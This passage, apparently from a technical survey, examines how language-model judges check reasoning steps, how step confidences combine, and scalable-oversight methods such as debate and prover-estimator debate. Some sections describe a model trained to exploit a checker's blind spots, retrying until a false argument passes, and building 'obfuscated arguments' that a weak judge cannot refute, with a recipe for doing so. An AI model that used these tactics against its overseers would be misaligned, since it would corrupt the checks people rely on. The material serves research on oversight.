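| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |

The NLI classifier was the best judge of whether a passage supported a claim, although it was much smaller than the others. It was the worst at judging inferences, where it did barely better than approving every one. It also tended to reject good steps, the opposite of what you would expect if it only matched words. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims doesn't carry over to more complex reasoning. An off-the-shelf NLI classifier also did worse than GPT-4 on Weir and colleagues' RDTE data.

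The language models had the opposite bias. Apart from PaLM 2, they scored above 85 on the good steps but only about 33 to 47 on the bad ones. When most steps are good, a judge like this can have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the errors.

Judging the steps separately worked better than judging the whole argument at once, even though the judgements of individual steps were unreliable. PaLM 2 scored 61.9 when it read a whole answer with its evidence and gave a single verdict, and 76.4 when a program combined its verdicts on the separate steps. GPT-3 improved more, from 35.6 to 71.9.

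These judges date from 2022 and 2023. The best recent evidence on steps outside mathematics is the study by Chu and colleagues, in which GPT-5.6 Sol rarely missed an unsupported step. But much of the model's work was probably similar to comparing claims with passages, as in REVEAL, and models could already do that fairly well in 2023.

### Believable conclusions

People are more likely to call an argument valid if they agree with its conclusion. Psychologists call this *belief bias*, and language models have it too. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models had to choose the conclusion that followed from some premises. The models favoured plausible conclusions whether or not they were valid.

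Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 short arguments of four kinds:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

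A judge with belief bias will do well on the robin and mouse examples, where logic and common sense agree, and badly on the whale and rose examples, where they conflict. Twelve of the models did better when the two agreed. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points, ranging from under 2 for the best models to as much as 46.9 for the worst.

Belief bias may not explain all of the large gaps. Half of the arguments used nonsense words like "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, most of the arguments whose validity supposedly matched their believability were invalid, and most of the others were valid. Given their totals, a model that called every argument invalid would show a gap of about 52 points, even though it ignored what the conclusions meant. The small gaps for the best models are easier to interpret because those models got nearly everything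 right.

A research contest described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) measured the problem more carefully by comparing each system's accuracy across all four kinds of argument and lowering the score of any system whose accuracy depended on the kind. One entry, *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), started with an NLI classifier and trained it further on program-generated arguments to teach it to separate validity from plausibility.

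Most people find I2 believable because building more runways sounds like an obvious way to reduce congestion. A step checker with belief bias may therefore pass it even though the premises are about pathways in general. Such a checker will also be most likely to pass faulty steps that support popular misconceptions, where a careful check would be most useful.

Other text in the prompt can also influence a model's judgment. Poddar and colleagues found that adding four worked examples lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, although one of them warned against belief bias. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judged whether another system had successfully moved a database, and could inspect the result itself. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. When the prompt also contained a false, unfavorable assessment from a supposed expert, the model confirmed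 the same 200 rows but deferred to the expert and failed the work, with a score of 0.70. A model that judges entailment steps should therefore not see anyone else's assessment of the argument, including that of the model that wrote it.

### Proofs with nothing to believe

Tests in formal logic can measure how well models check steps when word meanings and prior beliefs can't interfere. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces ProofGrid, a set of tests in which letters stand for statements. A typical step derives $B$ from $A \Rightarrow B$ and $A$. The prompt explains every rule, and a program determines the correct verdict.

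One of the tests contains 300 proofs, half of them faulty, with an average length of 31 lines. To get credit for a faulty proof, a model has to identify the first error, not just reject the proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 94%. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 23%. When only its yes-or-no verdicts counted, it was right 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

Weaker models also differed greatly in strictness. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 97% of the 300 proofs, while Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84%. A threshold or instructions that work for one model may therefore be useless for another.

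Even the best models tested did poorly on much longer proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave four of them 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, of which 41 were correct and 9 contained a single error. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the right verdict 69% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have scored 82%. Even if it missed all nine errors, it must have rejected at least six correct proofs. GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-5.2 at filling in missing parts of proofs but scored 18 points lower at checking these long ones, so a newer model that reasons better isn't necessarily a better checker. Stronger models released since then may well do better.

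The models were also inconsistent. GPT-5 rejected a step from $\neg(\neg A \wedge C)$ to $A \vee \neg C$ because the step skipped a line the rules required, but in another proof it accepted a step of the same form with different letters. Asking about each step separately can help with some of these lapses. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write a faulty inference in the middle of a proof but reject the same inference on its own.

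### Showing the judge only the step

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, built a system that isolates steps in this way. It takes an ordinary chain of thought and checks it as follows:

1. A model reads only the question and lists the facts, assumptions and constraints. It doesn't see the reasoning, so it can't adjust the problem to suit the answer.
2. A model rewrites the reasoning as small steps. Each inference has to list its premises and name the rule it uses.
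3. A program redoes the calculations and confirms that every premise comes from the question or an earlier step.
4. A judge receives the premises, the named rule and the claim, and decides whether the claim follows by that rule.
5. A judge checks whether the final answer follows from the claims already established.
6. If anything fails, the original model receives a description of the error and tries again, up to five times.

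There are only four rules: applying an if-then statement, combining two facts, chaining two equalities, and "direct deduction", which covers everything else. Naming a rule could expose a weakness in the airport tree, because a premise that says congestion *usually* decreases isn't a strict if-then statement. But the step could still count as "direct deduction", which would give the judge little more guidance than an ordinary NLI classifier has.

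Zhong and colleagues compared VeryTrace with Chain-of-Verification, a simpler method in which a model writes questions to check its own answer. These are the percentages of problems solved when the same Qwen model did all the work:

| Task | No checking | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Planning a robot's route | 60.3 | 70.0 | 89.3 |
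| Working out family relationships from a story | 36.0 | 70.3 | 70.0 |

VeryTrace did no better than the simpler method on the family stories, the task closest to entailment trees. A program could do hardly any of the checking on that task, so nearly all of it depended on the judge. On the mathematics problems, replacing the program's checks with a model's judgement lowered the score to 83.3%, the same as with no checking, but this was a drop of only two problems out of 30.

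When a weaker model, Llama 3.3, wrote the answers, VeryTrace solved 61.7% of the stories and Chain-of-Verification solved 44.0%. But VeryTrace still used the stronger Qwen model as its judge, which could explain the difference.

All these figures measure the whole cycle of rewriting, checking and repair. Zhong and colleagues didn't compare the judge with one that saw everything, so we can't tell from these figures how much it gained from seeing only the step. An experiment by Do and colleagues is more direct evidence that a narrower view helps, because hiding later steps made a judge better at spotting errors. In a separate test on school mathematics, VeryTrace's checker accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the good ones.

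Translating steps into formal logic gives a more rigorous check, but only 17–23% of the EntailmentBank explanations that Quan and colleagues tested were provable at first. Repairs raised this to 69–79%, though they could add dubious premises, such as that anyone who oversees a construction site also oversees traffic.

### When the writer learns what passes

An error rate like 9.7% no longer holds once a search picks the arguments that the checker scores highest, because the rate describes arguments that weren't selected for their ability to pass.

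Training a model to pass the checker can make this worse. Suppose the checker overlooks reversed conditionals, such as the claim that areas gain pathways as congestion decreases. A model rewarded for every accepted step may learn to use such steps whenever it has no valid way to reach its conclusion. This can happen without the model understanding the checker or intending to deceive it, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. Running the same checker again won't help much, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

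The checker's scores may rise whether the arguments are improving or the model is finding more ways to get bad steps accepted. To tell the difference, the developer needs people, or a different kind of checker not used in training, to examine a fresh sample of steps that the original checker accepted.

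## Do small gaps add up over a long argument?

Even when a verifier assigns 98% confidence to every step in an argument, there can be good reason to doubt the conclusion. How much doubt depends on the number of steps and whether they tend to fail together.

Imagine a tree whose root is false. Either the last step failed, meaning that its premises were true and its conclusion was false, or at least one of its premises was false. If a premise was false, the same choice applies one level down. The tree is finite, so tracing the fault downwards must end at a failed step or a false leaf. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

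$$P(\text{root false}) \;\le\; \sum_i P(\text{leaf } i \text{ false}) \;+\; \sum_j P(\text{step } j \text{ fails}).$$

The philosopher Ernest Adams developed this idea for valid arguments, where only the premises are in doubt. He called the probability that a statement is false its *uncertainty*. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with first proving this, in 1966.

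Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses a matchbox to illustrate how uncertainty in the premises limits uncertainty in the conclusion. The box has length 1 and holds two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if one premise is 90% likely and another is 80% likely, there is at least a 70% chance that both are true, so anything that follows from them is also at least 70% likely.

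The result extends to imperfect steps if each step gets an added premise, like the ones Achilles kept offering the Tortoise, saying that if the step's other premises are true, so is its conclusion. The doubt about the step then becomes one more uncertainty to add to the sum. A verifier usually estimates how likely the conclusion is *given* the premises. A step fails only when its premises are true and its conclusion is false, so if that probability is 98%, the step fails at most 2% of the time.

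### Adding, multiplying or taking the weakest step

Suppose an argument has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of holding, and its leaf premises are certain. The sum rule guarantees that the conclusion is at least $1 - 20 \times 0.02 = 60\%$ likely. If the steps fail independently, the chance that they all hold is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. Scoring the argument by its weakest step gives 98%. The rules drift further apart as the argument gets longer:

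| Steps at 98% | Sum rule | Product rule | Weakest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 60% | 67% | 98% |
| 50 | 0% | 36% | 98% |
| 100 | 0% | 13% | 98% |

The sum rule never understates the chance that at least one step fails, provided the individual probabilities are right. This holds whether or not the steps fail independently, because the rule describes the worst case, in which no two steps ever fail together. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, mistakenly list independence among its assumptions.

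The product rule, which Entailer uses, is right if the steps fail independently, or if each score is the probability of a step's conclusion given that *everything* earlier in the argument is true. A verifier shown only the premises directly beneath a conclusion estimates a slightly different probability.

The weakest-step rule, which NLProofS uses, is accurate only if the weakest step fails whenever any other step does. Otherwise it overestimates the chance that every step holds, because that chance can't be higher than the weakest step's. It can still help rank arguments or find the step that most needs attention.

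A rule for combining step scores can rank arguments well without giving a meaningful probability that an argument is correct. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares such rules for picking the best of several solutions to a mathematics problem. The average did slightly better than the minimum, but the researchers kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. If 19 steps are certainly right and one is certainly wrong, the average is 95% even though the proof is invalid.

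Some models score a step by the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns against multiplying these scores, because each one already depends on the work up to that step. The last score is a better guide to the whole solution than the product.

Barrett and colleagues applied the sum and product rules to part of an argument that an AI system is safe to deploy. The claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. It rested on seven judgements, and they gave each an illustrative probability between 60% and 90%. The product rule gave 17% confidence in the claim, and the sum rule gave a lower bound of zero. To be 95% confident in the claim under either rule, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each judgement.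 With 20 judgements, they would have needed about 99.7%.

They also note that both rules can penalise thoroughness. Splitting a step scored at 98% into two scored at 99% leaves the argument's overall score almost unchanged. But if the verifier gives each smaller step its usual 98%, the more careful argument scores lower. Smaller steps help only if they are more certain and the verifier's scores reflect that.

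### What shared errors do

The seven judgements in the safety argument are probably not independent, since the same team and budget may be responsible for both detecting attacks and shutting the system down. When steps share a cause of failure, they tend to fail together. If the only thing that can go wrong is one misunderstanding with a 2% chance of ruining all 20 steps, the whole argument holds 98% of the time.

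For given step scores, then, clustering can make an argument more likely to hold than the product rule suggests. But it can also leave some arguments much less reliable than the average suggests. Suppose a verifier's approvals are right 99.6% of the time in familiar subjects and 90% in unfamiliar ones. If one argument in six is about an unfamiliar subject, the average is 98%. If errors are independent within each subject, a 20-step argument that passes every check holds about 92% of the time in a familiar subject and 12% in an unfamiliar one. A supervisor who knew only the average would expect 67% in both.

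In *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues make each step's confidence score depend on earlier steps, so evidence of an early error lowers confidence in later ones. They report that, on two sets of mathematics problems, this reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by 76% compared with the best simpler method.

Shared errors matter most when someone relies on a second argument as a backup, because the backup is worth much less if it draws on the same evidence as the first. When two trees support the same conclusion and each has a 40% chance of failing, both fail 16% of the time if their failures are independent. If they rely on the same source, an error in it can make both fail together, as often as 40% of the time.

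A conclusion is also more reliable if it can still be true when some of the premises are false. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion "Exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on every answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the uncertainties sum to 10, so this conclusion has no guaranteed probability above zero. "At least 600 are Democrats" is safer because it can be false only if 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong.

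Adams and Levine allow for such spare premises by dividing each premise's uncertainty by the size of the smallest group that includes it and breaks the argument when removed. They count only groups in which every member is needed to break the argument. Here that size is 30 for every premise, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most $629 \times 0.01 / 30$, or about 21%. This bound holds however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more errors is negligible, but Adams and Levine point out that independence is an assumption about the world that can't be derived from logic.

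A premise that the argument doesn't need has a weight of zero, so doubts about P2 in the airport tree shouldn't lower anyone's confidence in I1.

### Lotteries and prefaces

A verifier that outputs only "yes" or "no" hides the accumulating doubt. Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox*, from 1961, shows how badly this can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* works through a version with 100 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose you accept any statement that is at least 99% likely. You then accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all 100. Together these statements entail that every ticket will lose, which you know is false.

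The reasoning is valid and every premise passes the test. The sum rule's worst case also occurs here. Each statement has an uncertainty of 1%, exactly one of them is false, and the uncertainties add up to 100%.

David Makinson's *preface paradox* (1965) raises the problem without using numbers. The mathematician Raymond Wilder apologised in the preface to his 1952 textbook for the errors it must contain, and the 1982 reprint had three pages of corrections. Wilder presumably believed every statement in the book, having written it, but also believed that at least one was false.

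The lottery and preface paradoxes both rely on the rule that if it is rational to believe each of two things, it is rational to believe both together. Kyburg rejected this rule, and many philosophers have agreed. Makinson later defended a weaker version as a "lossy" rule in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*. Edgington explains that the rule seems natural because combining two nearly certain beliefs loses little certainty, but the loss grows each time you apply the rule.

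Someone checking an entailment tree is in Wilder's position. They can reasonably accept every step and still reject the root, even if they can't say which step is wrong. It is a mistake to treat approval of 20 individual steps as approval of the whole tree. To avoid it, a supervisor needs to keep each step's probability, or at least remember that each approved step was only judged probably correct.

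### When a word changes meaning

The sum rule assumes that a sentence makes the same claim each time it appears. In ordinary language, it may not.

In the airport tree, P3 is the claim that traffic congestion usually decreases as an area gains pathways. Someone checking whether P3 is true will probably think of roads and cars. Someone checking the step to I2 will probably take "traffic" to mean whatever uses the pathways, because otherwise the step doesn't work. Both might correctly report 98% for the claim they had in mind, but neither has checked whether evidence about cars applies to aircraft. That gap has no score, so it isn't included in the sum, even though it could be as large as 100%.

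A word's meaning can shift gradually over a long argument. "Safe" might first mean that regulators approved a drug, then that its benefits outweigh its risks for most patients, and finally that it won't harm this patient. Each change may look too small to mention, and a verifier who sees one step at a time never compares the first meaning with the last. Writing out the meaning in each sentence also helps here, because it exposes the change.

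Edgington has a related example in which the wording makes a bad inference look like a good one. If Mary will probably get a higher mark than John, and John a higher mark than Sue, then the sum rule limits how unlikely it can be that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if Mary will probably beat John at tennis, and John will probably beat Sue, you could still consistently believe that Mary has no chance of beating Sue. The tennis inference fails because "beats", unlike "gets a higher mark than", isn't transitive.

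### Carrying doubt forward

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, introduce ARES, a method that lowers a claim's score when the claims it depends on are doubtful. They begin with an algebra problem in which a fraction equals 2/5. A model copies this as 3/5, makes another error, and arrives at $5x = 9x - 20$. The last step, solving this equation to get $x = 5$, is valid, but its conclusion is wrong because of the earlier errors.

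A judge that takes all the earlier claims as premises will approve the last step. A judge that sees only the original problem may reject good steps because they depend on intermediate results it can't see. ARES instead uses each earlier claim as a premise some of the time, in proportion to how well supported it is:

1. Include each of the original premises with the probability that it is true, or simply include them all.
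2. Ask a verifier how likely the next claim is, given only the claims included so far, and record the answer.
3. Include the new claim with that probability. A claim that scores 0.8 therefore has an 80% chance of becoming a premise for later claims.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the argument.
5. Run the whole procedure many times and average the recorded scores for each claim.

The verifier in these experiments was a language model that chose one of seven labels, ranging from "very likely" (1.0) to "very unlikely" (0), with "likely" at 0.8 and "neutral" at 0.5.

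Here is how it might work on the airport tree, with made-up scores. P1, P2 and P3 are always included. I1 scores 1.0, so every run keeps it. I2 scores 0.8, so about four runs in five keep it. H scores 0.4 in the runs that keep I2 and 0.2 in the others. Its overall score is

$$0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.36.$$

Most of the doubt comes in at the step from I2, which scores 0.8, to H, which scores 0.36. Multiplying the scores along the chain would give 0.32. ARES gives slightly more because H has a little support even without I2. When each claim depends entirely on the one before, ARES gives the same result as multiplying, so 20 steps at 98% still end at about 67%.

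In general, the score of the $k$th derived claim is

$$\tau_k = \sum_{\alpha} \Pr[\alpha]\; \mathcal{E}\big(C(\alpha),\, C_{n+k}\big),$$

where $C_{n+k}$ is that claim, $n$ is the number of original premises, $\alpha$ is one way of choosing which earlier claims to include, $C(\alpha)$ is the resulting set of premises, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the verifier's score. There are $2^{n+k-1}$ possible choices, usually far too many to try, which is why ARES samples them.

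### How many samples?

You and colleagues prove that if an argument has $m$ derived claims and ARES uses

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every estimated score is within $\varepsilon$ of the exact $\tau_k$. For 20 claims, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.05, this is $\ln(800)/0.005$, or about 1,337 samples.

The proof uses the sum rule again. For one claim, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits the chance that the average is off by $\varepsilon$ or more to $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. For $m$ claims, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most $m$ times this limit. Setting that product equal to $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives the formula. An explanation of the method on the blog DebugML leaves out $m$, so its formula covers only one claim, for which 738 samples are enough.

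Longer arguments need few extra samples. With 200 claims instead of 20, the number of samples rises only to about 1,798. Greater precision requires many more, since halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number. Many runs include the same premises, so ARES can reuse the verifier's answers. You et al. needed only 3% to 31% as many answers as the formula implies.

### Does it find more errors?

To test ARES on long arguments, You and colleagues generated chains of abstract rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG". They removed one rule the argument used, which made every claim from that point on unsupported. The table gives scores out of 100 for sorting supported claims from unsupported ones, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Both kinds of claim count equally, and giving every claim the same label would score about 33.

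| Steps | ARES | One judge reads the whole chain | Each step checked against all earlier claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 67.3 |
| 10 | 93.6 | 75.0 | 53.8 |
| 20 | 97.8 | 58.6 | 44.0 |
| 50 | 89.0 | 38.5 | 34.0 |

In one chain, a model used a nonexistent rule to derive SG, then a real rule to derive C6 from SG. Both simpler methods scored the second step 1.00, while ARES scored it 0.00.

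These chains suit ARES because one mistake invalidates every step after it. When You and colleagues inserted mistakes that no later step depended on, the plain judge did about as well as ARES.

The results on more natural reasoning are also mixed. On PRMBench, a set of mathematics solutions, ARES scored 64.0 and the plain judge 64.3. With a smaller verifier, Qwen3-4B, the plain judge scored 67.5 and ARES 63.6. On DeltaBench, which has much longer solutions, ARES scored 70.8 with GPT-4o-mini and the plain judge 38.1. But checking each step against all the earlier claims scored 69.9, so most of the improvement came from judging steps separately rather than from carrying doubt forward. You et al. suggest that errors in these datasets spread less, and that when errors do spread, the labels don't always count the later claims as errors.

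Both verifiers are weak by current standards. A stronger verifier might detect without ARES that a later step depends on an earlier mistake, in which case ARES would help less.

The guarantee is also limited to how close the estimate is to $\tau_k$, which depends entirely on the chosen verifier. If that verifier accepts reversed conditionals or misses a change in the meaning of "traffic", ARES will estimate the resulting score very precisely, and more samples won't correct it. Nothing ensures that claims labelled "likely" are true 80% of the time. If only 60% are true, ARES will understate the doubt at every step, as would the sum and product rules.

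## Can a weak judge rely on checking one step at a time?

Finding an argument is usually harder than checking one, since a search may face trillions of possible sequences of steps while a judge reads only the finished one. Overseers hope to use this difference. A step is *locally checkable* if a judge can assess it from its premises alone. If every step is locally checkable, a judge can check an argument they could never have found.

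Some faults don't lie in any single step, so even a good step checker will miss them. A capable model may also get many chances to find a bad step that the judge will accept.

### Faults between the steps

Suppose a model generates an argument that a new runway will cut delays because airlines will keep to their timetables, and that airlines will keep to their timetables because the runway will cut delays. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but the argument is circular. A program can detect the circularity if the repeated sentences are identical, but may miss it if the wording differs.

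A tree can also leave out evidence that would undermine a step, but only if the step is defeasible. For example, "New runways usually reduce congestion, so this one probably will" is reasonable until the reader learns that the airport's last two runways filled up within a year.

A judge who checks one step at a time can also miss that "traffic" may change meaning within the airport tree, and can miss the tree's unsupported jump to "most effective".

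*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes similar problems in experiments on *debate*. In this method, two debaters defend opposite answers and break their arguments into smaller claims until they reach a disputed claim simple enough for a less knowledgeable judge to decide. People played both roles. Some debaters made claims that were individually true but misleading together, so Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer the claims support overall.

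To deal with ambiguity, they let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate continued. A checker could do the same with the airport tree by asking a fresh copy of the model whether "traffic" in P3 includes aircraft. The answer would commit the model to one meaning.

### Trying until something passes

Repeated attempts can get a whole argument past a judge, just as they can get a bad step past a search's verifier. If each argument for a false claim has a 1% chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is

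$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

Letting a model retry until an argument passes can make the judge's approval almost worthless. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the judge accepts 90% of arguments for true claims and 1% of arguments for false ones. If the model gets one attempt per claim, about 99% of the accepted claims are true. If it gets 200 attempts, the judge eventually accepts nearly all the true claims and 87% of the false ones. Only about 54% of the accepted claims are then true, even though the judge is just as accurate on each argument.

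The attempts may not be independent. If the 1% comes from a few false claims that the judge always gets wrong, trying again won't help with other false claims. But a model that learns from its rejections could succeed sooner than one that makes independent attempts.

To keep the risk over 200 independent attempts to 1%, the judge could miss at most about one bad argument in 20,000. It may be easier to limit the number of attempts, or at least to tell the judge how many failed.

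### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem they couldn't fix. Sometimes both debaters know an argument is wrong, but neither can find the mistake. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Their simplest example involves a huge number, N, that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that N isn't prime without revealing its factors, and there is no known fast way to find them. A dishonest debater could still argue, in a slightly adapted version of their example:

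```
N is prime.
|
+-- N has no factor from 2 up to X.
+-- N has no factor from X + 1 up to the square root of N.
```

The step is valid, and exactly one of the premises is false. The debater can keep splitting the ranges until there are 1,000 leaves, 999 of them true. The honest opponent knows one leaf is false but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing which.

A judge could learn to distrust arguments like this one. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about the physics questions they used in their debates, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. They give a general recipe for producing them:

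1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely if it is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports the answer.
4. Repeat the process.

If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has several false claims to build on and doesn't need to know which claims are false. A model could therefore produce an obfuscated argument without deliberately hiding anything.

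Honest arguments can be just as hard to judge. One honest argument already had about 30 statements when less than half of it was written out. The debaters' probabilities for its final claims differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

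They conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few flaws. Most existing entailment trees are small enough to check in full, but reading every leaf doesn't help a judge who can't tell which leaves are true.

### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a form of debate in which a model can defeat a bad argument without finding the flaw. One model, the *prover*, makes the argument, and another, the *estimator*, assigns probabilities to its claims:

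1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together. The prover gains points if these suggest that it was right about the earlier probability, and loses points if they suggest it was wrong.
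4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. When the claim is simple enough, a person decides whether it is true, and this settles the last bet.

If the estimator gave a claim probability $p$, the prover's score for that bet is

$$w \cdot a \cdot (z - p).$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the prover's answer is "too low", −1 if it is "too high" and 0 if it is "about right". The outcome $z$ is 1 for true and 0 for false. In rounds before the last, a random draw from the estimator's new probabilities determines $z$. The weight $w$ grows each round, so an honest prover that eventually exposes an error can make up its earlier losses. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

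Suppose the prover's argument depends on ten claims all being true, and both models can determine that exactly one is false but not which one. The estimator can then assign each claim a 90% probability and the whole argument a probability of zero. If the prover picks a claim at random and bets that 90% is too low, its average score, ignoring the weight, is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$, so it gains nothing from obfuscation.

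Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average gain from such bets close to zero. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of smaller claims in each round. That term is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten, so the prover has to break claims into only a few parts at a time.

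An honest prover is sure to win only if it knows the answers to all the smaller claims and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some small $\rho$.

For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. About 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If the errors fall on a random quarter of the 200, each study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to be overturned, so $\rho = 4$. $\rho$ would also be 4 if 2,000 of 3,000 studies found that the drug works.

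Entailment trees are much less stable, because each conclusion is supposed to need all its premises. By the sum rule, errors in $q$ premises can change the conclusion with probability up to $q\varepsilon$, so $\rho = q$. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average score of only

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

in a debate that goes $d$ levels deep. For a tree with two premises per step and ten levels, this is 1/2,048. Such a tree has 1,024 leaves, so the method has essentially no advantage over checking leaves at random. It helps when there are several independent reasons for a conclusion, which is exactly what a single entailment tree leaves out.

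Barnes made a similar objection to the original version of the paper in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a less technical account of it. Barnes thought the original definition of stability ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The 2026 revision uses a different definition because the original main theorem contained an error. An honest prover can still lose with a correct argument if it cannot produce a stable version of that argument.

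Barnes also thought the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments could plausibly have won with better tactics, such as using more independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that such evidence helps, but point out that a judge may not be able to tell whether it is independent.

The estimator can't be a weak judge either. In reply to another comment, Irving wrote that the method needs the estimator to know what the prover knows, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't handle. The weak judge is the person who answers the last, simplest question, and the theorem assumes this answer is right.

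*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train models this way, which went badly. Guan and Hou trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on reading-comprehension questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover hardly changed during training. In a transcript from a larger model, the smaller claims had little to do with the larger claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou used other language models in place of a human judge and didn't test obfuscated arguments. Their results show that the method is hard to train with small models, but they don't settle whether it would work with strong ones.

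### Learning to check

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a verifier can learn from examples if it finds out, after checking each argument, where the first bad step was. The paper assumes that steps are locally checkable, but in a looser sense, because the verifier sees the problem and all the earlier steps and can assume that those steps are correct. The verifier could therefore notice a word changing meaning, which a judge who sees only the immediate premises might miss.

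The verifier can make a *soundness mistake* by accepting a bad step, or a *completeness mistake* by rejecting a good one. Suppose it starts with a million candidate rules for judging steps, one of which is always right. If it follows the majority of the rules that haven't yet been wrong, each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining, so it makes at most 19 mistakes, any of which could be soundness mistakes.

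A verifier that must never accept a bad step has to reject a step whenever any remaining rule would. In the worst case, each wrongful rejection eliminates only one rule. Balcan and colleagues' formula gives these limits for a million rules:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

For some sets of rules, the limits are much lower. Balcan and colleagues also define a measure that gives the exact worst-case number of mistakes for any set of rules.

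The other main result is that a good verifier can greatly improve a weak model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing a good next step if all the earlier ones are good. It will get a 20-step argument entirely right about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and makes the model try again after a bad one, 16 tries per step are enough to finish the argument at least 99% of the time.

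With a learned verifier, the system gives up if it can't find a next step that the verifier accepts. The theorem gives upper bounds on how often the system gives up and how often it produces a wrong argument. The bound on wrong arguments depends on the verifier's soundness errors, and if the verifier makes none, the system never produces a wrong argument.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which repeated attempts made the judge's approval almost worthless, because here the verifier trains on the steps that the model writes after being rejected, and the guaranteed error rate covers the whole process, including the retries. Balcan and colleagues prove that training on the model's interactions with a perfect verifier is not always enough. A learned verifier will sometimes reject a good step, and the model may respond with bad steps that never appeared in the training data.

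The promise applies only to the model and the kind of problem used in training, so it wouldn't cover a model that a developer later trained to get past the verifier.

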